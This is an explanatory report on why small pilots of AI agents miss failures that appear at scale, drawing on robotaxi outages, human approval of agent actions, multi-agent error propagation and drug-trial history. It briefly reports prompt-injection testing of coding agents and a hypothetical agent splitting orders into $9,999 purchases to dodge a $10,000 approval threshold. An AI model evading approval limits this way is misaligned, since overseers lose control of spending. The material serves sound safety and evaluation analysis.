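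A pilot can measure how often an agent repairs minor mistakes, because these are common. If the agent misreads 100 dates and corrects 90 of them before they matter, the pilot provides a decent estimate of its repair rate for dates. That rate may not apply to payments or deletions, which the agent may be unable to reverse even if it notices the error immediately.

### A million steps without an error

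*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that took error correction much further. MAKER solved a Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which involves moving discs between three pegs, in over a million moves. Leading models on their own could reliably solve the puzzle only with five or six discs, which takes at most 63 moves.

MAKER gives each move to a separate model call, which receives only what it needs for that move. No call therefore sees a long history of earlier moves. The system asks for the same move repeatedly until one answer leads every other by *k* votes, and it discards badly formatted answers because they often come with bad reasoning. If the right answer has probability *p* and a single wrong answer has the rest, the right one wins with probability

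1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

If an agent gets each move right 99% of the time and doesn't use voting, it has practically no chance of making a million moves without an error. Voting lowers the error rate by sampling answers for each move until one is ahead by a set number of votes. A lead of three votes cuts the error rate to about one in 970,000, which gives a 34% chance of completing the 1,048,575 moves of a 20-disc Tower of Hanoi puzzle without an error. A lead of four raises that chance to 99%. Small models without reasoning were good enough for this method.

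If the model is usually wrong on a step, voting makes a wrong answer more likely. At *p* = 40%, the right answer wins 23% of votes with a required lead of three, and under 2% with a lead of ten. Pushkin and Abbé found this problem in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces swap places. Most moves were easy, but the models got a few wrong more than half the time. On a version with 168 moves, OpenAI's o4-mini succeeded in 16% of runs with voting. It succeeded in 56% when it also predicted several moves ahead after a disagreement, which could expose a bad move by leading to a contradiction.

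Splitting and voting therefore suit tasks where the steps can be specified in advance, the model's most common answer to each step is right, a program can tell whether two answers match, and the system can collect the votes before it acts. Reading the total from an invoice meets these conditions. Deciding whether an email is forged may not, because a convincing forgery could make most of the votes wrong, and voting would then make the wrong payment more likely.

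### Succeeding on every attempt

An agent's average success rate doesn't show whether it can do the same task every week. Repeated-run reliability, written pass^*k*, is the chance that it succeeds on all of *k* attempts at one task. Suppose an agent attempts each task once a week and completes 90% of runs. If every run has the same independent chance of success, the agent has a 66% chance of completing a given task four weeks in a row. If it always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest, the chance for a randomly chosen task is 90%.

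Real agents lie between these extremes. GPT-5 always succeeded on a third of METR's tasks, never succeeded on another third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on each task in the last group, its pass^4 (the chance of succeeding in all four of four runs) is 35%, compared with 6% if all the tasks were equally hard. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which the 50% horizon for succeeding four times out of four was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than for a single run. Under the half-life model, with all tasks of the same length equally hard, it would be four times shorter.

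A model can improve on average without becoming more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over 24 months and found that overall reliability, which included consistency, had risen much less than accuracy.

Estimating pass^*k*, the chance that an agent succeeds in all *k* runs of a task, takes at least *k* runs of each task. Suppose the agent pays a branch's invoices correctly in five runs out of six. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six runs, and five of those contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^4 is 33%. With enough tasks, this method can use a short trial to predict how reliably the agent will handle 40-message mailboxes next month, as long as the agent and the work stay the same.

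Using pass^2 to predict a longer run is riskier. This treats a 48-step run as two 24-step runs in a row. In Zhao's first experiment, the share of 48-step runs that were correct to the end was 50 percentage points lower than the share of pairs of these runs in which both were correct up to step 24. For the second model, at 96 steps, the gap was 13 points. An agent that repairs its mistakes well could do better than pass^2 predicts, but the managers can't learn that from short runs either.

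Zhao recommends setting checkpoints in advance and recording whether each run is still correct at each one. In a trial on the full mailbox, the managers could check the payments after 40, 400 and 4,000 messages as well as at the end. If the agent makes one wrong payment in the first 400 messages and 30 in the next 3,600, its error rate has more than tripled, and the managers know to look for the cause before the year-end run.

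## What fails only when many agents run at once?

An agent that would complete every run correctly if it ran alone can still fail because of what other agents are doing at the same time. Driverless taxis are the best-documented case. Like office agents, they work unattended and ask a person for help when they are unsure, though they are built differently.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo designs its robotaxis to treat a junction with dead traffic lights as a four-way stop. A car can usually cross by itself, but it sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that crossing is safe and waits for the reply, which normally comes quickly.

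In January, Waymo (2026) gave California's regulators a timeline of the traffic-light failures. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point. The first lights failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars waited at dark junctions. The company suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Over the whole period, the fleet recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, including some caused by congestion or other drivers rather than dark signals. In over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself.

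The confirmation checks suited a small fleet but helped to block the streets once the fleet was large. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from the following week, reports that the checks had worked well in smaller outages. The company had introduced them "out of an abundance of caution during our early deployment" and was now refining them "to match our current scale". The post also reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Anyone who had tested the fleet only between noon and 4 p.m. would have concluded that it could handle a blackout.

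The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of which had caused the power cut. At least 63 times, someone had to retrieve a car by hand. The authority also mentions over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this is probably the number of stops, not cars. Waymo's phone line for emergency services was overloaded too. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called it 31 times and that emergency staff once spent 53 minutes on hold.

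Waymo's staff now get an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. They can also mark an area as blacked out, so cars there ask for confirmation less often. These fixes address the December failure, but later failures had other causes. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco on 4 July 2026. By August the company was operating in 15 cities, and *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (The Star, 2026) reports that its cars kept meeting situations they had no set response for. Before a storm in November, Waymo reduced its fleet and then paused the service, but two cars still got stuck on the streets, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*.

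### When every agent asks for help at once

Suppose 800 agents share 20 human helpers. Each agent normally needs help once an hour, and each answer takes a helper one minute. The helpers can answer 1,200 requests an hour and receive 800, so nearly every agent gets an answer right away. Then a single event makes every agent need help six times as often. The table compares this deployment with a pilot that has 8 agents and 2 helpers.

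| | Pilot | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 8 | 800 |
| Helpers | 2 | 20 |
| Requests the helpers can answer per hour | 120 | 1,200 |
| Requests per hour, normally | 8 | 800 |
| Requests per hour, as the event begins | 48 | 4,800 |
| Agents at a standstill as the event continues | about 1 | about 600 |

In the release, 80 requests arrive in the first minute and the helpers answer 20. After ten minutes, about 380 agents are waiting. The number levels off at about 600, because waiting agents don't send new requests. By then, each request takes about half an hour to reach a helper. If the event ends then, the helpers need most of an hour to clear the backlog. In the pilot, the same event causes delays of a few seconds.

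The pilot copes because it has one helper for every four agents, while the release has one for every 40. At the release's ratio, eight agents would get a fifth of a helper, but a company has to put at least one person on duty. A small pilot therefore tends to have much more help per agent than the release will. Waymo's ratio is close to the release's. Its *Advice not control: the role of remote assistance* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43.

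Twenty helpers seem like plenty on ordinary days. If the agents' needs are unrelated, their requests average out, and the hourly total stays between about 740 and 860 in 19 hours out of 20. It would almost never reach 1,200 by chance, so months of smooth operation don't show what happens when one cause affects every agent. Testers could expose the problem with 40 agents and one helper instead of 800 agents and 20 helpers, as long as they trigger the event themselves.

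Real queues can be worse than this one. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith speculates that sorting and assigning requests poorly could cause longer delays than the shortage of helpers alone. Smith also notes that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so helpers might have to free particular cars first. A stalled car can also create congestion that makes other cars ask for help, so requests keep increasing.

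Outsiders can't do this calculation for robotaxis because they don't know how often the cars send requests for help. A US senator asked seven companies for this figure, and none disclosed it, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reports that Waymo refused even to say how many cars had stalled in the blackout, citing trade secrets. Waymo released its figures three weeks later.

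### Approvals

A bookkeeper who approves an agent's payments is also a helper. At six invoices per run, the chain's pilot of 300 runs a month produces 1,800 payments, and the release of 12,000 runs produces 72,000. If each approval takes 30 seconds, the monthly work rises from 15 hours to 600. Two hundred bookkeepers could manage that between them, but a central team of four would spend practically all their working time on it, with none to spare for the last day of the month. The chain would then probably let the agents pay most bills without asking, so the release would run with much less supervision than the pilot that justified it.

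An overloaded approver can also click "yes" without reading the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported in August that users approved 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, so they evidently read some things more closely than others. In 25% of interactive sessions, users had switched off permission requests from the start.

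Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which researchers replaced the text of one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so people may be more careful with their own files. Still, the decline suggests that a short pilot may show human checking at its best, because approving requests is new to the people doing it.

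An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands, and in August Anthropic made it the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code. Anthropic was evaluating its own product, but the gap between the check and the testers is very large. Having a person also review the 116 commands the check allowed would have added little in this experiment, since the testers refused only 6 of them.

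People also supervise difficult work less than easy work. Anthropic estimated in a February 2026 study that a person was involved in some way in 87% of agents' tool calls on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on highly complex ones. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. If a pilot covers only simple tasks, its managers will overestimate how much human attention later runs will get.

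Close supervision can also hide faults. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn that pilots may sometimes involve more human oversight than the full deployment will, "potentially masking coordination issues that emerge when human involvement is reduced". They don't measure how often this happens. Suppose a supplier sends the same invoice to two branches, and both agents prepare to pay it. A bookkeeper reviewing one of the payments remembers a colleague mentioning the bill and refuses the payment. The pilot's record shows no double payments, so the managers conclude that the agents don't make them. After the release, nobody reviews the payments, and the supplier gets paid twice. The managers could have seen the risk by counting every refusal or correction in the pilot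 as an agent failure.

### Agents that make the same mistake

The chain's 200 agents all use the same model and standing instructions, so a bill that confuses one may well confuse the rest. Suppose the government changes a tax rule, and each agent has a 1% chance of misapplying the new rule. The agents' mistakes could be unrelated, or could all come from one misunderstanding.

| | Unrelated mistakes | One shared mistake |
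|---|---|---|
| Average number of agents that get it wrong, out of 200 | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that a pilot with 5 agents shows no mistake | 95% | 99% |
| Chance that all 200 get it wrong | practically zero | 1% |

The average is the same in both columns, but the shared mistake is less likely to appear in the pilot and far more damaging when it does happen. With a dozen such changes a year, the chain would have about an 11% chance of every branch going wrong at once on at least one of them. Two wrong tax payments are a nuisance, but 200 on the same day could empty the company's account. Correlation between one user's runs is a separate problem, which makes a pilot's sample effectively smaller.

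Robotaxi fleets have the same weakness when their cars depend on shared software or a shared service. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 cars from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in Wuhan at about the same time. Some passengers were stuck inside for up to 90 minutes, according to *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026), which cites the traffic police and gives no established cause. A fault in one car is very unlikely to have stopped so many at once.

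Using several different models should help, but perhaps less than hoped. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Two models with no publicly known connection, one from Google and one from Writer, agreed on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. Most pairs agreed less than that, but more accurate models tended to agree more. If that pattern has continued, a chain that buys its agents from two of the best vendors may get less protection than it would expect from two separate products.

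The same problem affects agents that check each other. Reid and colleagues describe an invented bank with five fraud-detection agents, all adapted from one base model. A new type of fraud uses wording that the base model misreads, so all five agents miss it, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. The chain would make the same mistake if it counted a second copy of its invoice agent as an independent check.

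### Crowded services and markets

Agents can also fail together because they use the same service at the same time. Under the pilot's light load, a dropped bank connection causes a double payment in one run out of 2,000. Suppose that on the last afternoon of the month, 200 agents make the bank's computer so busy that this happens in one run out of 20. If each agent completes one run that afternoon, there will be about ten double payments. At the pilot's rate, the chain would expect one double payment every ten such afternoons. The agents' software has the same fault, but their combined load triggers it a hundred times as often. The ceiling from the rule of three holds only for runs made under the pilot's load.

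Markets can also become crowded when an agent has to choose among many others. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), by Microsoft researchers, simulates a market in which customers' agents search for restaurants or building contractors, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, and pay. It measures "consumer welfare", which is what customers gain from getting everything they asked for, minus the price. One experiment, with 100 customers and 300 restaurants, varied the number of search results each customer's agent received.

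Raising the number of results from 3 to 100 reduced customer welfare by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see, and tended to accept the first offer they received. In a separate test with three offers, models chose the first one 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business.

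Accepting the first offer wastes more money as the number of options grows. If suppliers' prices are spread evenly between £100 and £200, the first offer costs £150 on average. The best of three costs about £125 and the best of 100 about £101, so the agent gives up £25 in the small market and £49 in the large one. This explains why the agents gained nothing from extra options, but not why they did worse. The researchers suggest that longer lists led the agents to contact more unsuitable businesses, whose messages filled the context window and whose offers often came first.

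When the researchers instead gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. A pilot with three approved suppliers would resemble that condition, so an agent could look excellent in the pilot and still choose poorly once the chain let it buy on the open market. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully.

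Suppliers may also change their behaviour once enough customers use agents. If agents take the first offer, a supplier gains more by answering fast than by charging less. A supplier wouldn't reorganise its business to win five branches in a pilot, but it might for thousands of customers. The simulation couldn't show this because its businesses didn't learn from earlier sales. Its designers argue that testers should simulate whole markets, since some problems are "apparent only at scale". Reid and colleagues similarly recommend raising the number of agents in simulations and looking for the point at which the system's behaviour changes.

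### Errors passed between agents

In the examples so far, the agents mostly did separate jobs. When one agent's output becomes another's input, a mistake can spread from one agent to the next. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical manufacturer whose forecasting agent misreads a chart and reports demand of 105,000 units instead of 10,500. The purchasing agent orders materials for 105,000, the planning agent rearranges the factory, and the transport agent books a fleet of trucks. Each does its job correctly given the number it received. A person would probably have questioned a tenfold jump, but agents often accept each other's output.

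Agents can also work against each other when they have different goals. In another of the report's examples, a stock agent tries to keep the shelves full while a cash agent tries to spend as little as possible. The cash agent requires approval for any order above $10,000, so the stock agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. A limit on single payments, like the chain's £1,000 limit, would miss this kind of splitting. The chain would also need a limit on the total paid to each supplier per week.

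The evidence is better for teams of agents that share one task. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues, mostly from Google, compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. They tested 260 combinations of model, task set and way of organising the agents, and gave the teams and the single agent the same overall computing budget.

On financial analysis, a team with a coordinating agent succeeded 63% of the time and a single agent 35%, a relative improvement of 81%. The work split naturally into parts, such as reading company filings and following the news. On a planning task set in Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, a single agent succeeded 57% of the time and a team whose members worked separately 17%, a relative drop of 70%. Averaged over all the tasks and types of team, teams performed practically the same as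 a single agent (−0.3%). Teams tended to do worse wherever a single agent already succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks.

The study also estimates, from the agents' transcripts, that teams of separate agents amplify errors 17.2 times. This figure measures the extra work that coordination failures cause, not the increase in failed tasks. Teams failed at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the rate of single agents. A coordinator that checked the others' work reduced the 17.2 to 4.4, but its messages added tokens, and teams with a coordinator used almost four times as many tokens as a single agent.

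These teams had at most four agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which the benefit of adding agents levelled off or reversed as teams grew, because the agents repeated each other's work and spent more effort coordinating.

A pilot can reveal this kind of failure quite easily if it uses the same team of agents as the release, because every run involves the whole team. The risk is greater when an organisation tests its agents separately and connects them later. For example, the chain might test an invoice agent for a month and an ordering agent for another month, then let the ordering agent send its orders straight to the invoice agent without ever having tested the two together.

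### Attackers

A small pilot is rarely worth attacking. Suppose a fraudster needs £10,000 worth of work to develop a trick that steals £1,000 from one user in 100. The fraudster could expect to steal £50 from the agents in five branches, but £1 million from 100,000 customers using the same product. Wider use makes the attack profitable even though the agent is no easier to fool. Because the customers share a model, a trick that fools one agent also has a good chance of fooling others. A pilot that saw no attacks is therefore little evidence of how the agent will cope with them.

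Organisations can hire people to attack an agent before release. Anthropic commissioned a test of several models in which outside evaluators tried to trick coding agents with instructions hidden in material the agents read. Between 0% and 19% of the attempts succeeded, depending on the model and its safeguards. The 0% result comes from 720 attempts per model. If those attempts were independent, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the true success rate at about 0.4%. But the evaluators repeated 72 scenarios ten times each, and if repeats of a scenario nearly always end the same way, the upper bound is closer to 4%. Both bounds also assume that future attacks will resemble the tested ones.

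## What do the stages of drug testing miss?

A company tests a new drug on people in three phases, each usually larger than the last, before asking a regulator for approval to sell it. The phases work like a pilot that grows in steps. Some harms still appear only after approval, and in the best-documented cases researchers have worked out why the trials missed them.

### The three phases

| Phase | Main question | Usual number of people | What the company needs before moving on |
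|---|---|---|---|
| I | How does the body process the drug, and what side effects appear as the dose rises? | A few dozen, often healthy volunteers | A range of doses that people tolerate |
| II | Does the drug seem to work against the disease, and what are its common short-term side effects? | Up to several hundred patients | Preliminary evidence that it works |
| III | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | Several hundred to several thousand patients | Enough evidence for a regulator to approve it and for doctors to prescribe it properly |

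The numbers for phases II and III come from the US Code of Federal Regulations. The phases generally run in order, but the rule, published online as eCFR's *Phases of an investigation*, allows them to overlap.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) estimates that about 33% of drugs move on from phase II and 25% to 30% from phase III, so about one in eleven drugs that start phase II passes both.

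A phase III trial takes one to four years, but each patient may take part for much less time. Pivotal trials, on which the FDA bases its approval, mostly have fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist.

Companies also often exclude patients from trials if they have other serious illnesses or take certain other medicines, partly to protect them and partly because their other problems would make the drug's effects harder to see. Many trials exclude pregnant women too, but in 2025 international regulators endorsed a draft guideline on including them, according to NSF, a product-testing organisation.

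Phase III is meant to test a drug under conditions closer to ordinary use. TWU's *Clinical Trials Phases*, a university guide, describes it as covering different populations, different doses and combinations with other drugs. A good later phase therefore changes who takes the drug, for how long and with what else, as well as how many people take it.

### How many patients, and for how long?

In 1994 regulators from the United States, Europe and Japan agreed on how many people should take a drug before approval if patients will use it for more than six months to treat a condition that isn't life-threatening. FDA's *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995) puts the total at about 1,500, including people who take the drug only briefly. Of these, 300 to 600 should take it for six months and at least 100 for a year.

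Regulators still use these figures. The European regulator's page *ICH E1 Population exposure* lists the guideline, ICH E1, in its current version. Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* (2026), which reports on the June meeting of the body that issues the guideline, mentions no revision.

The table shows how likely each group is to include at least one case of a side effect. The last column uses the rule of three.

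| Patients taking the drug | Side effect in 1 in 100 | Side effect in 1 in 1,000 | Side effect in 1 in 10,000 | Highest rate still plausible if there are no cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500, mostly for a short time | almost 100% | 78% | 14% | 1 in 500 |
| 600 for six months | 99.8% | 45% | 6% | 1 in 200 |
| 300 for six months | 95% | 26% | 3% | 1 in 100 |
| 100 for a year | 63% | 10% | 1% | 3 in 100 |

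The regulators expected trials to give a good picture of side effects that about 1% of patients have within three months, but not of those that affect fewer than 1 in 1,000. They accepted small numbers of patients for the longer periods because the available evidence, which they called incomplete, suggested that most side effects first appear within a few months. Japan accepted as few as 500 patients in total because it required companies to monitor the drug after approval.

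A side effect can also occur during a trial without anyone recognising it as one. If a patient has a heart attack, the drug may have caused it, or the patient might have had it anyway. To tell the difference, researchers need a similar group of patients who don't take the drug, and according to the guideline, longer studies often don't have one.

For some drugs, the regulators wanted more patients than the standard numbers. Their reasons included a danger seen in animals or in similar drugs, and the use of a drug to prevent illness in healthy people, only a few of whom would benefit. Both reasons applied to the rotavirus vaccines that followed RotaShield.

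### A harm too rare for the trials

RotaShield was the first US vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in small children. The United States licensed it in August 1998, and its maker withdrew it in October 1999 because it could cause intussusception, a blockage in which one part of the bowel folds into the next. One child in 2,000 to 3,000 develops intussusception from other causes before their first birthday, according to *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, a history by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

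Some infants in the trials before licensing developed intussusception. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* reports five cases among 10,054 vaccinated infants and one among 4,633 infants in the comparison groups. Even if the vaccines had not raised the risk, at least five of the six cases would have occurred among vaccinated infants about 39% of the time by chance.

The figure of 10,054 also overstates the evidence on RotaShield, because it combines 27 trials of several candidate vaccines. Only about 7,000 infants received RotaShield itself. The CDC later estimated that the vaccine caused one or two extra cases per 10,000 infants. Those 7,000 would therefore have had about one extra case on average, which can't stand out when a few are expected anyway.

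The timing of the trial cases was also misleading. All five came after a second or third dose. Once the vaccine was in wide use, investigators found that the risk was 20 to 30 times normal in the two weeks after the first dose, three to seven times normal after the second, and no higher than normal after the third. Some of the five cases were therefore probably coincidences.

The regulators and their advisers took the cases seriously. The package insert listed intussusception as a possible side effect, and the government's vaccine advisers recommended watching for it. By July 1999 there were 15 reports, and the CDC recommended postponing further vaccinations. *Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine* (Murphy, Gargiullo and colleagues, 2001) later compared 429 infants who had had the blockage with 1,763 who hadn't, and estimated that the vaccine would cause one case for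 every 4,670 to 9,474 infants vaccinated.

### A trial designed around a known danger

When RotaShield ran into trouble, the drug company Merck was already testing another rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq. A new vaccine normally has data from 5,000 to 10,000 people before licensing. Merck instead planned a trial of at least 60,000 infants, with the option of adding 10,000 at a time up to 100,000 (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008, *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine*).

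They first estimated how many cases would occur without the vaccine. At the infants' age, about 50 cases occur per 100,000 infants per year. They counted about 102 days per infant, so they expected about eight cases among 60,000 infants even if the vaccine was harmless. Half the infants received the vaccine and half a placebo, so if the vaccine was harmless, each group should have about half the cases.

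After every confirmed case, an independent board checked how the cases were split between the groups, and it could stop the trial if the vaccine group had significantly more cases. For example, the board would have had grounds to stop if the first six cases had all been in the vaccine group. With a harmless vaccine, the chance of that is 1 in 64. To succeed, the trial also had to end with a 95% confidence interval that ruled out more than a tenfold increase in risk.

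Before relying on these rules, the researchers simulated them. With a harmless vaccine, the trial stopped early by mistake in 6% of simulations. With a vaccine as dangerous as RotaShield, it stopped in 85% or 91% of simulations, depending on which estimate of RotaShield's risk they used. Managers planning a trial of an AI agent could likewise simulate an agent with the failure they fear, to see whether the trial would catch it.

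Detecting extra cases required careful timing and follow-up as well as a large trial. Infants got their first dose at 6 to 12 weeks old, when natural cases are rare and extra ones are easier to notice. Staff contacted the families 7, 14 and 42 days after each dose, and completed the safety follow-up for over 99.9% of infants.

The trial needed one extra group of 10,000 infants. *Safety and efficacy of a pentavalent human-bovine (WC3) reassortant rotavirus vaccine* (2006) reports six cases within 42 days of a dose among 34,035 vaccinated infants, and five among 34,003 given placebo. After adjustment for the trial's design, the relative risk was 1.6 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 6.4). A second vaccine, Rotarix, also passed a trial of more than 60,000 infants.

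Both vaccines still turned out to cause intussusception, in roughly 1 to 5 of every 100,000 infants. Glass and Parashar write in *Rotavirus Vaccines* that it took more than seven years to establish this in the United States. One study found that RotaTeq caused 1.5 extra cases per 100,000 infants after the first dose. At that rate, Merck's whole vaccine group would have had an average of half an extra case. The trial was large enough to detect a risk the size of RotaShield's, but not one several times smaller.

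Health authorities kept both vaccines in use. Glass and Parashar cite an estimate that vaccinating every baby born in the United States in a year causes 45 to 213 cases of intussusception and prevents about 53,000 hospital stays. A trial has to be large enough to rule out the level of harm that would change the decision to use a vaccine, and here that level depended on how much good the vaccine did.

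The chain could choose the size of a trial in the same way. If another company reported that its invoice agent paid a bill twice in one run out of 2,000, the managers would need about 6,000 runs without a double payment to show that their own agent does better. They would also have to check every payment against the suppliers' statements. Unlike Merck, they wouldn't need a placebo group, because payment records can usually show whether the agent made the second payment.

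### Did Vioxx take 18 months to become dangerous?

Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx, or rofecoxib, in 1999 as easier on the stomach than older painkillers such as naproxen. A trial called VIGOR compared 4,047 patients on a high dose of Vioxx with 4,029 on naproxen. Heart attacks, strokes and similar events were 2.38 times as common with Vioxx, according to figures reproduced by Karha and Topol.

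VIGOR had no placebo group, so it couldn't show whether Vioxx was harming the heart or naproxen was protecting it. Naproxen makes blood platelets less likely to clot, although researchers weren't sure how much this mattered. VIGOR was also short, with only 1,067 of the patients on Vioxx still under observation after ten months and 531 after a year.

APPROVe, a three-year trial, tested whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the bowel. In *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*, Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005) reported that 46 of 1,287 patients on Vioxx had a confirmed event involving a blood clot, such as a heart attack or stroke, compared with 26 of 1,299 on placebo. The rates were 1.50 events per 100 patients per year on Vioxx and 0.78 on placebo, a relative risk of 1.92. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004.

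This harm was far more common than RotaShield's, at about seven extra events per 1,000 patients per year. But such events are also common without the drug, and short trials include few of them. If 750 patients had taken Vioxx for six months and 750 had taken a placebo, at the rates seen in APPROVe, there would have been about six events in the Vioxx group and three in the placebo group, too few to support a firm conclusion.

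Bresalier and colleagues originally wrote that the two groups had similar rates for the first 18 months and that the extra risk appeared only later. New Hampshire Public Radio's *Medical Journal Issues Vioxx Study Correction* (2006) reports that Merck used this claim in court to argue that short-term use was safe.

The claim relied partly on a statistical test of whether the ratio between the two groups' risks changed over time. The researchers had said they would use the logarithm of time in this test, but they used time itself. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published a correction in June 2006 and deleted the sentence about similar rates, according to HealthDay. Merck said the trial's overall results were unaffected, The Pharma Letter reported. The error did not change the main finding that Vioxx raised the risk, but it did affect the argument about 18 months. The journal's statistical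 consultant wrote that nobody could conclude from the data that a shorter course was safe, according to NEJM Clinician (2006).

The trial's final analysis, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), included follow-up after patients had stopped taking the drug. It counted a slightly different set of events, 59 in the Vioxx group and 34 in the placebo group. The relative risk did not change substantially over time, and the researchers concluded that the data were compatible with a risk that began early. There were too few events to show exactly when the risk began, but the evidence for an 18-month delay is weak.

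The right trial design depends on when the danger begins. If it had begun after 18 months, a one-year trial would have missed it even with 100,000 patients. If it began early, a large enough one-year trial with a placebo group could have found it. The same applies when an agent fails in its fifth month. If its notes have slowly filled with errors, only a long trial or one that starts with artificially aged notes will reveal the problem. But if the agent had the same small chance of failing every day, testing more agents for the first month would have worked just as well.

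APPROVe also excluded some of the people most likely to have heart trouble. Its researchers turned away patients with severe uncontrolled high blood pressure, a heart attack in the past year or a stroke in the past two years. They gave everyone placebo tablets for six weeks and kept only those who took at least 80% of them, so the patients in the trial were unusually careful. A pilot of an AI agent has the same weakness if it recruits only enthusiastic bookkeepers with tidy mailboxes.

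About 9% of the patients had a history of disease caused by narrowed arteries. Their relative risk was 9.59, compared with 1.58 for everyone else. The confidence interval for the first figure runs from 1.36 to 416, and the difference between the groups could be due to chance. A trial of 2,586 people can reveal little about a small group within it, even one that may be in the most danger.

### A harm that needs a second drug

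Terfenadine was a popular allergy drug from the 1980s. In most people, an enzyme quickly converted nearly all of it into fexofenadine, which relieved the allergy without affecting the heart. But some common medicines, including the antifungal ketoconazole and the antibiotic erythromycin, block this enzyme. When people took one of them with terfenadine, the unconverted drug could build up in their blood and disturb the heart's rhythm, sometimes fatally. The FDA required a prominent warning in 1992. Terfenadine left the US market in 1998, after its maker had begun selling fexofenadine as a safer replacement.

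An ordinary trial is a poor way to find such an interaction. Suppose one allergy patient in 100 also takes an antifungal, and the combination causes a rhythm disturbance in one in 100 of the patients who take both. A trial of 3,000 patients would include about 30 who took both drugs, and there would be only a 26% chance that any of them had the disturbance. If the researchers excluded everyone on antifungals, the chance would be zero however many patients they recruited.

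Researchers eventually demonstrated the problem by giving both drugs to a handful of healthy volunteers. They measured terfenadine building up in the blood and changing the heart's electrical signal, so they didn't have to wait for anyone to fall ill. This small test revealed more about the problem than thousands of people taking terfenadine alone, because the volunteers took the combination that caused it.

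Connecting agents to new tools or to each other creates a similar problem. The chain would learn more about how its invoice and ordering agents work together from a few runs with the two connected than from expanding the invoice agent's pilot from five branches to 50.

### How often new risks appear after approval

RotaShield, Vioxx and terfenadine are famous because they went badly wrong, so they can't show how often trials miss something important. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017) looked at all 222 new drugs and biologics (medicines made from living things) that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. It counted withdrawals for safety reasons, public safety announcements and new "boxed" warnings, the most prominent kind on a US drug label.

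Over a median of 11.7 years, about 71 of the 222 medicines (32%) had at least one such event. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) reports 123 events in total, including 61 boxed warnings, 59 announcements and three withdrawals. In most cases, the FDA responded to a new risk by warning doctors and patients while the medicine stayed on sale. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years (Medical Xpress, 2017), so a first year without one was weak evidence that a medicine had no undiscovered serious problems.

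These figures count FDA actions, which are only a rough guide to what the trials missed. The FDA may warn about a risk that later proves small, and it can't act on a harm that nobody has noticed.

Events were more common among biologics, psychiatric drugs and medicines that the FDA approved close to its deadline. They were also more common after accelerated approval, which lets a drug for a serious illness reach patients on early signs of benefit. But medicines that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events as the rest. So fast reviews don't seem to be the problem in general, perhaps because the FDA can quickly approve the medicines with the clearest evidence.

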